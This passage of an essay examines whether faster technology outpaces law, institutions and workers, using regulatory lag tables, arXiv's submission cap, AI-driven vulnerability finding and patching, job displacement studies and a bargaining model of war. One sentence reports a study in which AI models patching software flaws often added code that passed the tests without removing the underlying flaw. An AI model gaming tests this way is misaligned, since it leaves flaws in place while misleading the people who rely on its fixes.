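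Legal scholars call the tendency of law and oversight to fall behind technology the *pacing problem*. Gary Marchant and colleagues helped popularize the term in a 2011 book on the growing gap between new technologies and the law. Unlike Ogburn's term, it does not cover markets and customs, but it adds the claim that legal institutions are themselves slowing down. There is some support for this claim. American agencies must complete so many procedures, analyses and outside reviews to make a rule that they increasingly avoid rulemaking and issue informal guidance instead. Lawyers call this *ossification*. Dickinson acknowledges the trend in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article that otherwise opposes hurried legislation.

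David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is young, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Passing laws faster would not resolve this problem, known as *Collingridge's dilemma*, because legislators would still not know early on which laws to pass.

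Faster technology can make the dilemma worse. For example, a food additive might make people ill after eight years. If it takes twelve years to spread through the food supply, regulators have four years to act before it is everywhere. If it spreads in four years, it will already have been everywhere for four years when the evidence arrives, however quickly regulators work.

### From noticing a problem to enforcing a rule

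To respond to a new technology, an institution has to notice a problem, study it, decide what to do, carry out the decision and enforce it. The American response to high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second, shows how differently these steps can go. It became possible around 1998 and grew dramatically from 2005. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index briefly fell by more than 9% in what became known as the flash crash. On 10 June the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, published new rules requiring exchanges to halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five.

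The decision took about a month once a crash had forced everyone to address the subject. But the rules at first covered only larger companies' shares and some related products. The SEC also lacked the data to reconstruct what had happened in the market. More than two years after the crash, a system for tracking every order from start to finish was still years away.

Noticing a problem is probably the easiest step to shorten, since tools can search for signs of trouble continuously. Tools can also speed up the reading and calculation in a study, but if an illness takes eight years to appear, the study must still wait for the evidence. Decisions can be very quick in an emergency, but the fixed waiting periods that apply in ordinary times may persist even then. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that the American meeting on emergency authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine took place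 almost a month after the company announced its final trial results. One possible reason is that the Food and Drug Administration must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. A legislature could abolish that rule, but the notice gives outsiders time to read the evidence and object.

Carrying out a decision requires staff, training and equipment. In computer security, for example, businesses have to upgrade ageing systems that were not designed for current threats, as Geller (2026) reports in *‘What the hell is going on?’*. Enforcement can take years longer. The United States passed its main law against computer hacking in 1986, but serious prosecution is usually dated to a Secret Service operation in 1990.

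Norms do not go through such a sequence, because no authority issues them. People learn what others expect by watching and imitating them, and sometimes by offending them. A new norm works only once most people know that most others accept it.

### Asymmetric acceleration

MacAskill and Moorhouse use *asymmetric acceleration* to mean that technology speeds up while human thought, deliberation and institutional schedules do not. If everything sped up equally, they point out, the same history would happen faster. To illustrate the asymmetric case, they imagine the inventions of 1925 to 2025 arriving on their actual dates while everyone is awake for only one hour and 40 minutes a day. This is a tenth of a normal waking day, so it represents a tenfold speed-up. A threefold speed-up, which would already be very hard to achieve with tools that people direct, is equivalent to about five and a half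 waking hours a day.

The image exaggerates a little, since most people can ignore most inventions and leave them to specialists. It fits legislators and senior officials better, because the same few people have to attend to many different problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that faster progress would pose distinctive problems, partly because institutions usually learn by trial and error, which takes time. They do not claim that faster progress would be worse overall.

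A short calculation gives the size of the gap. Suppose a working rule always arrives *L* years after the technology it deals with, and technology starts to advance *k* times faster than before. Once the faster pace has lasted *L* years, the rules are behind by

*k* × *L*

years of change at the old speed. With a lag of five years and a threefold speed-up, the gap is 15 years, as if today's regulators were working from a description of the technology written 15 years ago.

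The gap widens gradually. While *t*, the time since the speed-up began, is less than *L*, the gap is *L* + (*k* − 1) × *t*. In the example, it is seven years at the end of the first year, 11 at the end of the third and 15 at the end of the fifth. Institutions that seem to be coping in the first year may therefore be much further behind by the fifth, even if they work just as hard.

The formula measures how far laws lag behind technology, not how much harm the lag causes. A list of banned compounds goes out of date when chemists invent drugs faster, but a law that requires a safety trial for every new drug does not.

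### How long past adjustments took

Researchers have measured few lags, and much of the evidence consists of individual cases. *The Conduit between Technological Change and Regulation*, a 2018 study by Kolacz and Quintavalla of how law has responded to new technology, describes the case of drainage windmills. Dutch farmers used them to pump water off their land into a shared storage basin. As the mills multiplied, the basin threatened to overflow onto the surrounding farms. In 1444 the water authority of Delfland, a district in Holland, made matters worse with a decree under which the mills pumped whenever there was enough wind. Disputes followed between owners of higher and lower land. The regional authorities enlarged the sluices and began to issue windmill permits, but Delfland did not fix a water level for the basin until 1562.

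| Change | Response | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| Printing with movable type in Europe, about 1439 | Britain's first copyright law, 1710 | 270 years |
| Delfland's decree on pumping, 1444 | Fixed water level, 1562 | 118 years |
| Dangerous factory machinery, about 1870 | Lasting workers' compensation laws in US states, about 1911 | 40 years |
| Powered flight, 1903 | Air safety laws in Britain (1920), the Soviet Union (1921) and the US (1926) | 17 to 23 years |
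| Telephone hacking, mid-1960s | US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 1986 | 20 years |
| High-frequency trading, 1998 | US trading halts after the flash crash, 2010 | 12 years |
| Cryptocurrency, 2009 | Polish law defining virtual currency, 2018 | 9 years |

These figures are weak evidence. The lag for high-frequency trading is 12 years measured from when it became possible, five years from when it became common, and about a month from the crash. The end date is just as uncertain, since a first law may not work. The examples are also biased, because people who collect them remember the laws that came late. When judges handle a technology under existing law, there is no date to record. The Dutch government started a large wind turbine programme in the 1970s and had noise rules within a few years, but people rarely cite this as an example of how law responds to technology.

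One of the few measurements of this delay covers a very small decision, changing the price of car insurance. Ippolito's 1979 study of the American market found that price changes took about 11 months in states without price regulation and 21 months in states with it. The difference shows how much time one procedure can add, but it is little help in estimating how long a society needs to adjust to a new weapon.

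The lags in the table get shorter towards the present. Seven hand-picked cases can't establish a trend, but they give a reason to question the *k* × *L* formula's assumption that the lag stays the same when technology speeds up. If aircraft had developed three times as fast from 1903 onwards, Congress would surely have acted sooner than it did. If it had still waited 23 years, the first federal air safety law would have arrived when aircraft were as advanced as those of 1972, which included jumbo jets.

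### Rules that wait for wide use

Kolacz and Quintavalla offer a reason why the lag might shrink. In the cases of money, windmills and data storage, they find that law usually responds to social change, meaning an invention's widespread use and the problems it causes, and seldom to the invention itself. On this view, faster invention need not overwhelm regulators, because most inventions need no regulatory response until many people use them.

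The paper's evidence is weaker than its conclusion suggests. It covers three selected groups of technologies, deliberately leaves out laws that legislators passed in advance out of fear, and claims no definitive answer. Leaving out those early laws makes it more likely that the remaining ones will follow wide use. Still, the pattern is plausible.

Let *D* be the time until wide use makes a problem obvious, and *R* the time from then until a working rule exists, so that *L* = *D* + *R*. If tools make both invention and its spread *k* times faster, the wait for wide use shrinks to *D*/*k*, and the gap becomes

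*k* × (*D*/*k* + *R*) = *D* + *k* × *R*.

Faster technological change multiplies only the response time. To illustrate with an invented split, suppose that 15 of the 23 years before the Air Commerce Act were spent waiting for flying to become common, and eight on the response. If technology had advanced three times as fast, the law would have lagged by 39 years of change at the historical pace (15 + 3 × 8). The simpler formula, which multiplies the whole delay, gives 69 years, and the actual lag was 23.

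If invention speeds up but everyday use does not, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, regulators will have time to prepare for many inventions before they are widely used. The premise that institutions lag behind technology is therefore weak for technologies that need thousands of adopters, but much stronger for those that spread as fast as software or that matter as soon as one user has them, such as the submarine sensor.

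### Scientific papers in 2026

Researchers post papers on the preprint server arXiv before peer review, and volunteer moderators screen the submissions. Monthly submissions doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, according to arXiv's announcement of its response, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026).

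From 1 October, arXiv limits each person to two submissions a month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what good practice is for authors who use AI. Before AI, papers took so long to write that nobody needed a formal norm for how many a person could reasonably submit, and moderators only had to restrain the rare author who submitted far more than usual. AI removed that limit, so arXiv had to make a rule before researchers had agreed on a norm.

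Submissions kept growing despite the cap, reaching a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is about 4% more than in September, but one month of data is not enough to tell whether submissions would have risen faster without the cap. The rule limits submissions per person, not the total, so about 21,000 people submitting two papers each would be enough to reach the October figure.

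Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, objects that moderators' working hours now determine how much science enters the record. Avasthi argues that research done with AI is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. That is close to human direction as defined here, yet the number of papers still surged. An institution can keep up by slowing everyone else down, but it then gives up some of the benefit of the faster tools. Paper counts are also a poor measure of how fast technology is advancing.

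### Software flaws and the people who fix them

AI can speed up one step of a response without speeding up the rest, as has happened in computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source developers access to a model called Mythos to find flaws in important software. (Open-source software is code that anyone may read and reuse, and volunteers maintain much of it.) By October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws, but its staff had been able to review only about 6,000 of them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identifies human checking as the bottleneck.

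Repairs were even further behind. By early November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings, of which 217 were marked as fixed, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a review by the security company VulnCheck. Since September, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

That ratio makes the problem look worse than it is. Many of the findings are unconfirmed, and 1,654 are duplicates. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. The ledger also covers only open-source projects, so it omits flaws that firms such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repair in their own products (Cornelißen 2026, *Glasswing*). The damage has also been small so far. VulnCheck found 442 officially catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and attackers are known to have exploited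 only two of them.

The case is still good evidence for one condition under which speed increases total harm, which is a fixed capacity to respond. Suppose maintainers can deal with 100 reports a month. If 300 arrive, the backlog grows by 200 a month and reaches 2,400 after a year. A new report then waits two years for attention. The lag has grown even though nobody is working more slowly, and it will keep growing as long as reports arrive faster than people can handle them.

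### Hurried patches and the outages of November 2026

Speeding up slow repairs can cause damage of its own. PHP is a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. In October 2026 the discovery of serious flaws in it, partly through AI, led to urgent calls for organisations to install updates. On 17 November an internal network that the US National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified information went offline. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Fox News that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up" as expected. The NSA said only that the outage happened during scheduled routine maintenance (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

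The outage was one of several that month. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November, a fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States on the 13th, and JPMorgan Chase had delays processing payments on the 16th. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the disruptions were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun to install in the summer, and said AI agents were not the cause.

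*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that banks also blamed outages on patches for flaws found by AI. But JPMorgan publicly blamed a software bug that had affected its hardware. Clayton's account of the NSA outage is therefore the best evidence linking outages to AI-driven patching, and it comes from one official's television interview.

Organisations have to trade speed against caution when they fix software flaws, whatever caused any particular outage. In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports warnings from former security officials that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase downtime. But organisations have good reason to hurry. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that hackers now use AI to analyse security patches and identify the flaws they repair.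 Publishing a patch therefore puts everyone who has not yet installed it in greater danger. An administrator can install it immediately and risk breaking something, or test it first and stay exposed for longer. Medicines regulators and legislatures face similar choices, since acting faster also tends to mean checking less.

### Whether lag is the right way to think about law

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, argues that technology and law develop together, rejecting the idea that technology runs ahead and law follows. Patents, public funding and liability rules influence what inventors build, and inventions change what judges and voters think is reasonable. Describing law as lagging makes technology look like a force that nobody chose, which gives officials an excuse to wait until it arrives.

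The history of Delfland's windmills supports Jasanoff. The water authority was involved throughout, and its decree helped create the danger of flooding. But it then took 118 years to fix the water level, so law can help shape a technology and still be very slow to correct the results. The warning about excuses is fair if people treat the lag as unavoidable. Much of the lag comes from choices, such as how many moderators an archive has or how many days' notice a meeting requires, and studying it step by step can show officials which choices to revisit.

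Dickinson accepts that legislatures and agencies are slow, but argues that rapid technological change does not call for rapid lawmaking, because general principles about fraud, negligence, contracts and property already cover most new harms. A lie that cheats someone out of money is fraud whether it arrives by letter or in an AI-generated video. Laws about particular technologies force legislators to guess how a technology will develop, and large firms have the motive and the means to influence these laws. Dickinson cites a Mississippi law that requires social media companies to verify their users' ages. Bluesky, a small network, stopped operating in the state, and its competitor Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply.

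This is a strong argument about the number of new laws a society needs. In the earlier formula *N* = *r* × *L*, good general law reduces *r*, the number of technologies that require a new adjustment each year. It also makes the long lags in the table less alarming, because a passenger injured in an aeroplane in 1920 could still sue the pilot under general law.

General law does not always work, however, as Ogburn's factory accidents show. American judges applied general principles to injured workers' claims, and those principles left many workers without compensation until legislators replaced them. A lawsuit also requires a victim, someone at fault and a court with authority over both. Often nobody is at fault for structural harm, since it can result from many people's reasonable choices. If one country's navy builds a sensor that exposes another country's submarines, nobody has been negligent,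 and no judge can erase that navy's knowledge of how to build it.

### Institutions that use the same tools

Perhaps the most hopeful objection is that institutions can speed up too, because regulators can use AI tools just as laboratories can. A ministry could use them to monitor new research, summarise thousands of public comments or check a draft law for contradictions. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) assumes, but does not argue, that people will remain able to deal with change in the coming decades, at least if they use AI tools and make institutions more agile.

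The bottleneck arithmetic from research also applies to government. Suppose a government response takes five years: 12 months to notice the problem, 12 to study it, 18 to decide, 12 to implement the decision and six for enforcement to take hold. If tools made noticing and studying instantaneous and halved implementation time, the response would take two and a half years, a remarkable achievement for any government. But if technology were advancing three times as fast, it would change as much in that time as it previously did in seven and a half years, so the rules would be further behind than before. To keep the gap at five years of change at the old speed, the whole response would have to take only 20 months, and the decision alone takes 18.

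MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to start building tools for better decisions now and to remove bureaucratic obstacles to using them. But they expect human brains and institutional schedules to remain bottlenecks even with superintelligent advisers. Narrow tools would presumably help less than such advisers.

Tools can help most where a machine can check their work, as in mathematics. Few institutional tasks can be checked this way, and even repairing software is harder than it looks. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested two leading AI models on repairing six serious software flaws under various conditions. A repair counted as successful only if it blocked every known exploit without wrongly changing what the program did. Both models had a low success rate. They often repaired only some of the vulnerable code, or added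 code that passed the tests without removing the cause. The work began in May 2026, and newer models may do better. A bad law is harder to detect than a bad patch, because its effects may take years to appear and lawmakers may disagree about what it was supposed to achieve.

Institutions also have to find time to buy the tools, train staff and change procedures while their ordinary work continues. Bales warns that many harms arriving together could exhaust a society's capacity to respond. Bales's example is Britain during the Covid pandemic, when a single emergency absorbed so much government, medical and scientific effort that at its peaks the health system had little to spare for anything else.

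## Workers and markets under fast technological change

Economists have measured how workers and employers adjust to new technology far more carefully than anyone has measured how laws lag behind it. Jobs are therefore a good place to test the harm premise, the claim that slower change would avoid or reduce serious harm. Past job losses clearly hurt the people who lost their jobs, but it is harder to establish how much of that harm came from the speed of change.

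### The same job losses at two speeds

Suppose 4% of the workers in an occupation leave each year because they retire, move away or find something better. If demand for their work falls by 3% a year, employers can adjust without dismissing anyone by leaving about three in four of the vacancies unfilled, and the occupation halves in about 23 years. If demand falls by 15% a year, the occupation halves in just over four years. In the first year, 15% of the jobs disappear but only 4% of the workers leave by choice, so employers dismiss the other 11%, or about one worker in nine. By the end of the fourth year, they have dismissed about 35 of every 100 people who held these jobs at the start.

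Let *d* be the yearly fall in demand and *q* the share of workers who leave anyway. The share that employers dismiss each year is

*d* − *q*, or zero if *d* is smaller than *q*.

Tripling the pace from 1% to 3% a year therefore causes no dismissals, while tripling it from 5% to 15% raises dismissals from 1% of workers a year to 11%. The argument from speed depends on thresholds like this one, above which the same total change does more damage when it happens quickly.

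The formula is crude. Workers may leave a declining trade sooner than usual, which reduces the harm, or stay because there are few other jobs. A dismissal also does little lasting harm if the worker soon finds a similar job, but the formula does not account for how often that happens or for pay.

### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels wrote that factory owners in industrial England grew rich while their workers stayed poor. The economic historian Robert Allen named the period after him. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) reports that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker grew by 90% and real wages by 123%.

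Allen's explanation is a shortage of capital. After 1800, inventions such as mechanical spinning and the steam engine made workers more productive, which had much the same effect on the economy as adding workers. The country needed more machines and factories, and more housing in the growing towns. Employers could not easily substitute labour for capital. Allen estimates that the *elasticity of substitution* between the two was about 0.2, meaning that when capital became 10% more expensive relative to labour, employers used only about 2% less of it per worker. Because capital was scarce, the profit rate rose from about 10% in the late 18th century to over 20% by the middle of the 19th.

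Workers on average saved nothing, so the money for new capital had to come from profits and rents. Allen estimates that

investment's share of national income = 0.196 × profits' share + 0.138 × rents' share.

Investment grew with profits. By about 1850 the stock of capital had caught up with the new technology, and wages began to rise along with productivity. Allen fitted the model only to the division of income in 1770 and 1860, but it also reproduces the timing of the changes in between, which supports it. In a simulation without population growth, the pause in wage growth disappears, so technology alone could not have caused it.

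If Allen is right, a faster burst of invention would presumably create a worse shortage of capital and hold wages back further. But *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) repeats the comparison with newer estimates of national output and finds a gap about half as large, with output per worker rising by 44% and real wages by 27% between 1770 and 1840.

Crafts also objects to the way Allen calculated labour's share of national income. The cost of living determines how well workers live, but labour's share depends on how wages compare with the prices of everything the economy produces. Cotton cloth and other exports were becoming much cheaper. Measured against the prices of what Britain produced, wages rose by 40% between 1770 and 1840, almost as much as output per worker. This changes the result for the years after 1800:

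| Share of national income | Labour | Profits | Land rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800, both estimates | 55.8% | 25.9% | 18.3% |
| 1840, Allen | 49.0% | 38.5% | 12.5% |
| 1840, Crafts | 59.2% | 28.3% | 12.5% |

On Crafts's figures, profits grew in the long run, but at the expense of landlords. Technological progress was also slow. Between 1800 and 1830, steam power added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Meanwhile, the population was growing about three times as fast as before 1770, which in earlier centuries would have pushed real wages down by about a quarter. Crafts concludes that the period does not give economists a historical example of fast labour-saving progress seriously reducing labour's share.

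That conclusion seems right, and it means Engels' pause is not evidence about the effects of faster technological change. Output per worker grew by less than half a percent a year until 1830, so the period can't show what a severalfold acceleration would do. It still shows that workers can wait a long time for their share of the gains. Even on Crafts's figures, output per worker rose by about 10% between 1800 and 1830, while the purchasing power of wages rose by less than 5%.

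National averages also hide how badly some workers did. Handloom weavers prospered at first because spinning machines made yarn plentiful, but the power loom then ruined them. Crafts reports that their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805 and was back at 75 pence by 1830. Their number fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850, about 5.6% a year. If 4% would have left each year anyway, the formula above would put dismissals at less than 2% of weavers a year. But weavers could lose most of their income without losing their work, so a count of dismissals would miss much of the harm.

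### Telephone operators

The automation of American telephone exchanges was much more abrupt, at least for people in any one town. In 1920, operators connected each local call by plugging wires into a switchboard, and this was one of the most common jobs for young women in the United States. Dial telephones let mechanical switches do the connecting. AT&T, which ran most of the network, usually converted a smaller city all at once, and the changeover took minutes.

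*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) covers 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched to dial telephone service by 1940. It compares the cities that switched, before and after the change, with cities that had not yet switched or never did. When a city switched, the number of young women working as telephone operators there immediately fell by 50% to 80%.

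To find out what became of the operators, Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,000 of them over ten years, from one census to the next. Most women changed their names when they married, so the researchers used family trees that amateur genealogists had put online. They compared the operators with other women of similar age and background who had jobs in the same neighbourhoods.

Operators whose city had switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among women who still had jobs, the former operators were about 10 points more likely to have moved into a lower-paying occupation.

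A city could recover from automation even though many of the women who lost their jobs to it did not. Younger women who entered the labour market after the switch were as likely to have jobs as earlier cohorts had been, because offices hired more typists and secretaries and restaurants hired more staff. Much of the secretarial growth was in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no evidence that wages fell noticeably.

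AT&T's internal memos described turnover of up to 40% a year among operators, and converting an exchange took two to three years of preparation. If a company had stopped hiring permanent replacements when preparation began, turnover at that rate would have left between 22% and 36% of the original staff by the switch, close to the share of jobs that survived. Turnover could in principle have absorbed most of the job losses, which helps explain why the harm fell on the women who had made a career of the work and did not intend to leave.

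In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021), Feigenbaum and Gross find that although mechanical switching was invented in the 1880s, AT&T took nearly a century to automate telephone operators' work nationally. Only 32% of its telephones had dials by 1930, and 60% by 1940. An operator who lost her job could look for work in a city that still had switchboards, and the displaced women did move more often than others. A software tool can reach every city in the same month, which would leave displaced workers without that option.

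Displaced operators also benefited from growth in other kinds of work. Automation did more damage to young women's employment in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression, when there was less of this growth. Suppose an occupation employs 2% of a country's workers and demand for it falls by 15% in a year. If 4% of its workers leave anyway, employers dismiss another 11%, or 0.22% of the national workforce. If ten such occupations decline together, employers dismiss 2.2%, enough to push an unemployment rate of 4% above 6% if none of those people finds work within the year. They would also compete with one another for the remaining openings.

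Narrow tools could do this. The mechanical switch performed one task, and it eliminated most of an occupation because that task was most of the job. But the tools would have to spread through many lines of work at once, and Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on diffusion gives reason to doubt they would.

### Places that recovered and workers who did not

Competition from Chinese imports offers more recent evidence of how long adjustment takes. Although this was a trade shock, not a technological one, it also removed demand for particular kinds of work, and much of the impact fell on a limited number of places. Economists had expected the effects to be modest because workers could move to other industries or regions.

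In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared American *commuting zones*, areas where people both live and work, according to how much their industries competed with Chinese goods. The shock stopped growing in 2010, but in 2019 the more exposed areas still had lower employment and lower income per person than they would have had without it. Import competition had reduced the share of the population working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points, more than half of the total decline.

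The expected migration mostly did not happen, as Bertrand (2021) stresses in *Comments and Discussion*, a response to the paper. Cheaper goods provided some compensation, but Autor and colleagues calculate that average real income fell in a substantial fraction of commuting zones, even with generous estimates of consumers' gains.

A later study, *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), linked census and employment records for 2000 to 2019 to follow individual workers as well as places. After 2010, the exposed places more than recovered the jobs they had lost, but the exposed workers on average did not recover. Former factory workers were more likely than comparable people elsewhere to stop working or take lower-paid jobs, and less likely to move to another area. Young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs accounted for almost all of the recovery in jobs.

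As with the telephone operators, the local economy adjusted largely by employing different people, though the two shocks were very different. A newcomer can choose a growing occupation, but someone in mid-career has skills suited to a declining one, and a house and family in the wrong place. This kind of adjustment happens as one generation of workers replaces another, and faster technology does not speed that up. If large shocks came every five years, many workers would face the second before they had recovered from the first.

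The China shock research compares regions, so it shows how much worse exposed places did than others, but not whether the country as a whole lost. Trade also differs from automation, because a factory that buys a better machine may sell more and hire people for other tasks, while a factory that loses its customers to a foreign competitor closes. Nobody can observe a slower version of the China shock. Both this research and the study of telephone operators compare a shock with no shock, or a large one with a small one, so neither measures how much harm the same job losses would have done if they had taken three times as long. The case that speed itself did the harm still rests mainly on calculations about attrition.

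### American jobs in late 2026

AI in late 2026 is already more general than the tools in this scenario, and a great many people use it. If technology were displacing workers much faster than they could adjust, employment figures should show some sign of it.

American unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026, as Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. The rate counts only people who are looking for work, and it fell because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 that month. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Hourly wages had risen by 3% in a year and prices by 3.7%, so the average worker could buy slightly less than a year earlier.

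Economists interpret these numbers in opposite ways. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong" and argued that employers were not adding jobs because hardly anyone was left to hire. But the job count would also stagnate if employers had lost interest in hiring. Meanwhile, investment in AI was creating work, and Rainey credits it with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November.

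The low unemployment rate is some evidence against the claim that AI is already displacing workers faster than the labour market can absorb them. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if technology advanced three times as fast, because few workers are displaced until jobs disappear faster than workers retire or quit. National averages can also miss serious harm to particular groups. In cities that switched to dial telephones, for example, later cohorts of young women were as likely to have jobs as earlier ones, even though many existing operators had lost theirs.

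### From lost jobs to unrest

The more alarming versions of the harm premise go beyond workers' personal losses to what large numbers of displaced workers might do to a political system. The best evidence that machines can cause unrest comes from the Captain Swing riots in the English countryside, named after an invented leader whose name appeared on threatening letters. The riots began in 1830, when farm labourers started burning barns and smashing machines, and there were more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties.

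Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. Horse-driven threshing machines let each worker thresh about five times as much. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to locate these machines, and compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with machines and 13.6% of those without.

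That difference could be misleading, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, or some other local condition may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which grew less readily on England's heavy clay, so parishes on clay had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to how discontented their labourers were. These parishes had been about as peaceful as others before 1830 but were markedly more peaceful during the riots, which is good evidence that the machines helped cause the unrest.

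The size of the effect is much less certain. Using differences in soil, Caprettini and Voth estimate that each machine recorded in newspaper advertisements led to more than six additional incidents, while a simple comparison gives about 0.4. But the advertisements missed most machines. Of 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines, only 36 had appeared in them. If the advertisements recorded one machine in nine everywhere, the larger estimate would amount to less than one additional incident per actual machine.

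Whether labourers had another way to make a living seems to have mattered more than how fast the machines spread. The threshing machine dates from 1786, and farmers began to adopt it more quickly after 1810, two decades before the riots. In parishes closer to manufacturing towns, the association between machines and riots was a third as strong. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons, on which poor families had kept animals. Caprettini and Voth treat these comparisons as suggestive, because the soil method does not work well in smaller samples. Speed also affects what alternatives people have, since slower change gives them more time to find or create other work.

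The year 1830 also brought bad weather, a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. Voth told the American Economic Association that the riots were like a wildfire. Someone will always throw a match, he argued, so the question is why the forest was dry. On this view, job losses make unrest more likely but not inevitable. Nearly three quarters of the parishes with threshing machines had no riot, and Caprettini and Voth describe unrest over technological unemployment as rare so far.

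Displaced workers in a modern democracy can vote, and Autor and colleagues cite research linking regional job losses to political extremism. They also cite work finding that import competition reduced local tax revenue and public services. If these effects spread across a whole country, they could weaken the institutions that have to manage the next technology, creating the kind of feedback loop Kilian describes. Each step has some support, but a shift in votes is far from a breakdown of government, and none of these studies examines effects that severe. The evidence that sudden displacement harms incumbent workers is strong, and the evidence that it can cause unrest is moderate, but the step from unrest to national catastrophe is largely conjecture.

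Unrest can also slow the technology that provoked it. *Rage Against the Machines*, a 2017 working-paper version of the threshing study, reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas where people had rioted. Unrest can hasten reform too, and Caprettini and Voth cite research that credits the riots with starting a period of institutional change. Slower adoption and faster reform might each narrow the gap between technology and adaptation, but the labourers suffered severely. The government sent in the army, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

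## Rapid shifts of power between states

A war between major powers would do far more damage than riots or job losses. Political scientists have a theory that predicts when a change in the balance of power will cause such a war, and the speed of the change is one of its variables. The theory is therefore more directly relevant to the harm premise than the studies of job losses can be.

### Why leaders fight when a bargain would cost less

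Suppose countries A and B dispute a territory worth 100. A has a 30% chance of winning all of it in a war, and the fighting would destroy 20% of its value. On average, war would leave A with 24 (30% of 80) and B with 56. Any peaceful division that gives A more than 24 and less than 44 would leave both countries better off. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why leaders fight wars instead of agreeing to such a bargain.

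Fearon argues that essentially two obstacles can stop rational leaders from reaching a peaceful bargain. One is private information, since each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each has reason to bluff. The other is a *commitment problem*, in which a peaceful bargain would suit both sides but one side cannot credibly promise to keep it later.

Faster technological change could make both obstacles worse. Governments hide their weapons research, so the faster that research moves, the more their rivals don't know. A government with a secret advantage may also be unable to prove the advantage without helping its rival copy or counter it.

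Private information does not explain every war. Robert Powell notes in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that in the usual private-information models, a fully informed government always prefers to concede whatever its opponent needs. But in 1939, after Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, British leaders became more willing to fight as they grew more certain of what they were facing. Powell therefore concentrates on commitment problems, and finds that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war even if neither side has private information.

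### Powell's condition

Suppose B is stronger today, but both countries expect A to overtake it soon. B could attack while it has the advantage. To prevent this, A has to offer B at least as much as B expects to get from war. A can hand over everything the territory yields this year and promise B a generous share later. But once A is stronger, it can demand more by threatening war, and B knows this. If everything A can credibly offer is worth less to B than fighting now, B attacks.

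Powell treats the territory as yielding one unit of income each period. A unit next period is worth *D* units today, where *D*, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The whole stream of income is then worth 1/(1 − *D*). Let *p*₁ be A's chance of winning a war today, *p*₂ its chance next period, and *d* the share of the income that war destroys.

If B fights today, it expects

(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *d*) / (1 − *D*).

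From next period on, A can secure *p*₂ × (1 − *d*) / (1 − *D*) by fighting, so it will never settle for less. The most it can credibly offer B today is everything else, which is worth

1/(1 − *D*) − *D* × *p*₂ × (1 − *d*) / (1 − *D*).

B prefers war if the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *D*), dividing by (1 − *d*) and rearranging gives the condition for war:

*D* × *p*₂ − *p*₁ > *d* / (1 − *d*).

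The left side measures how much stronger A is about to become, and the right side measures how much war would destroy relative to what would survive it. Bargaining fails when the shift in power is large compared with those losses.

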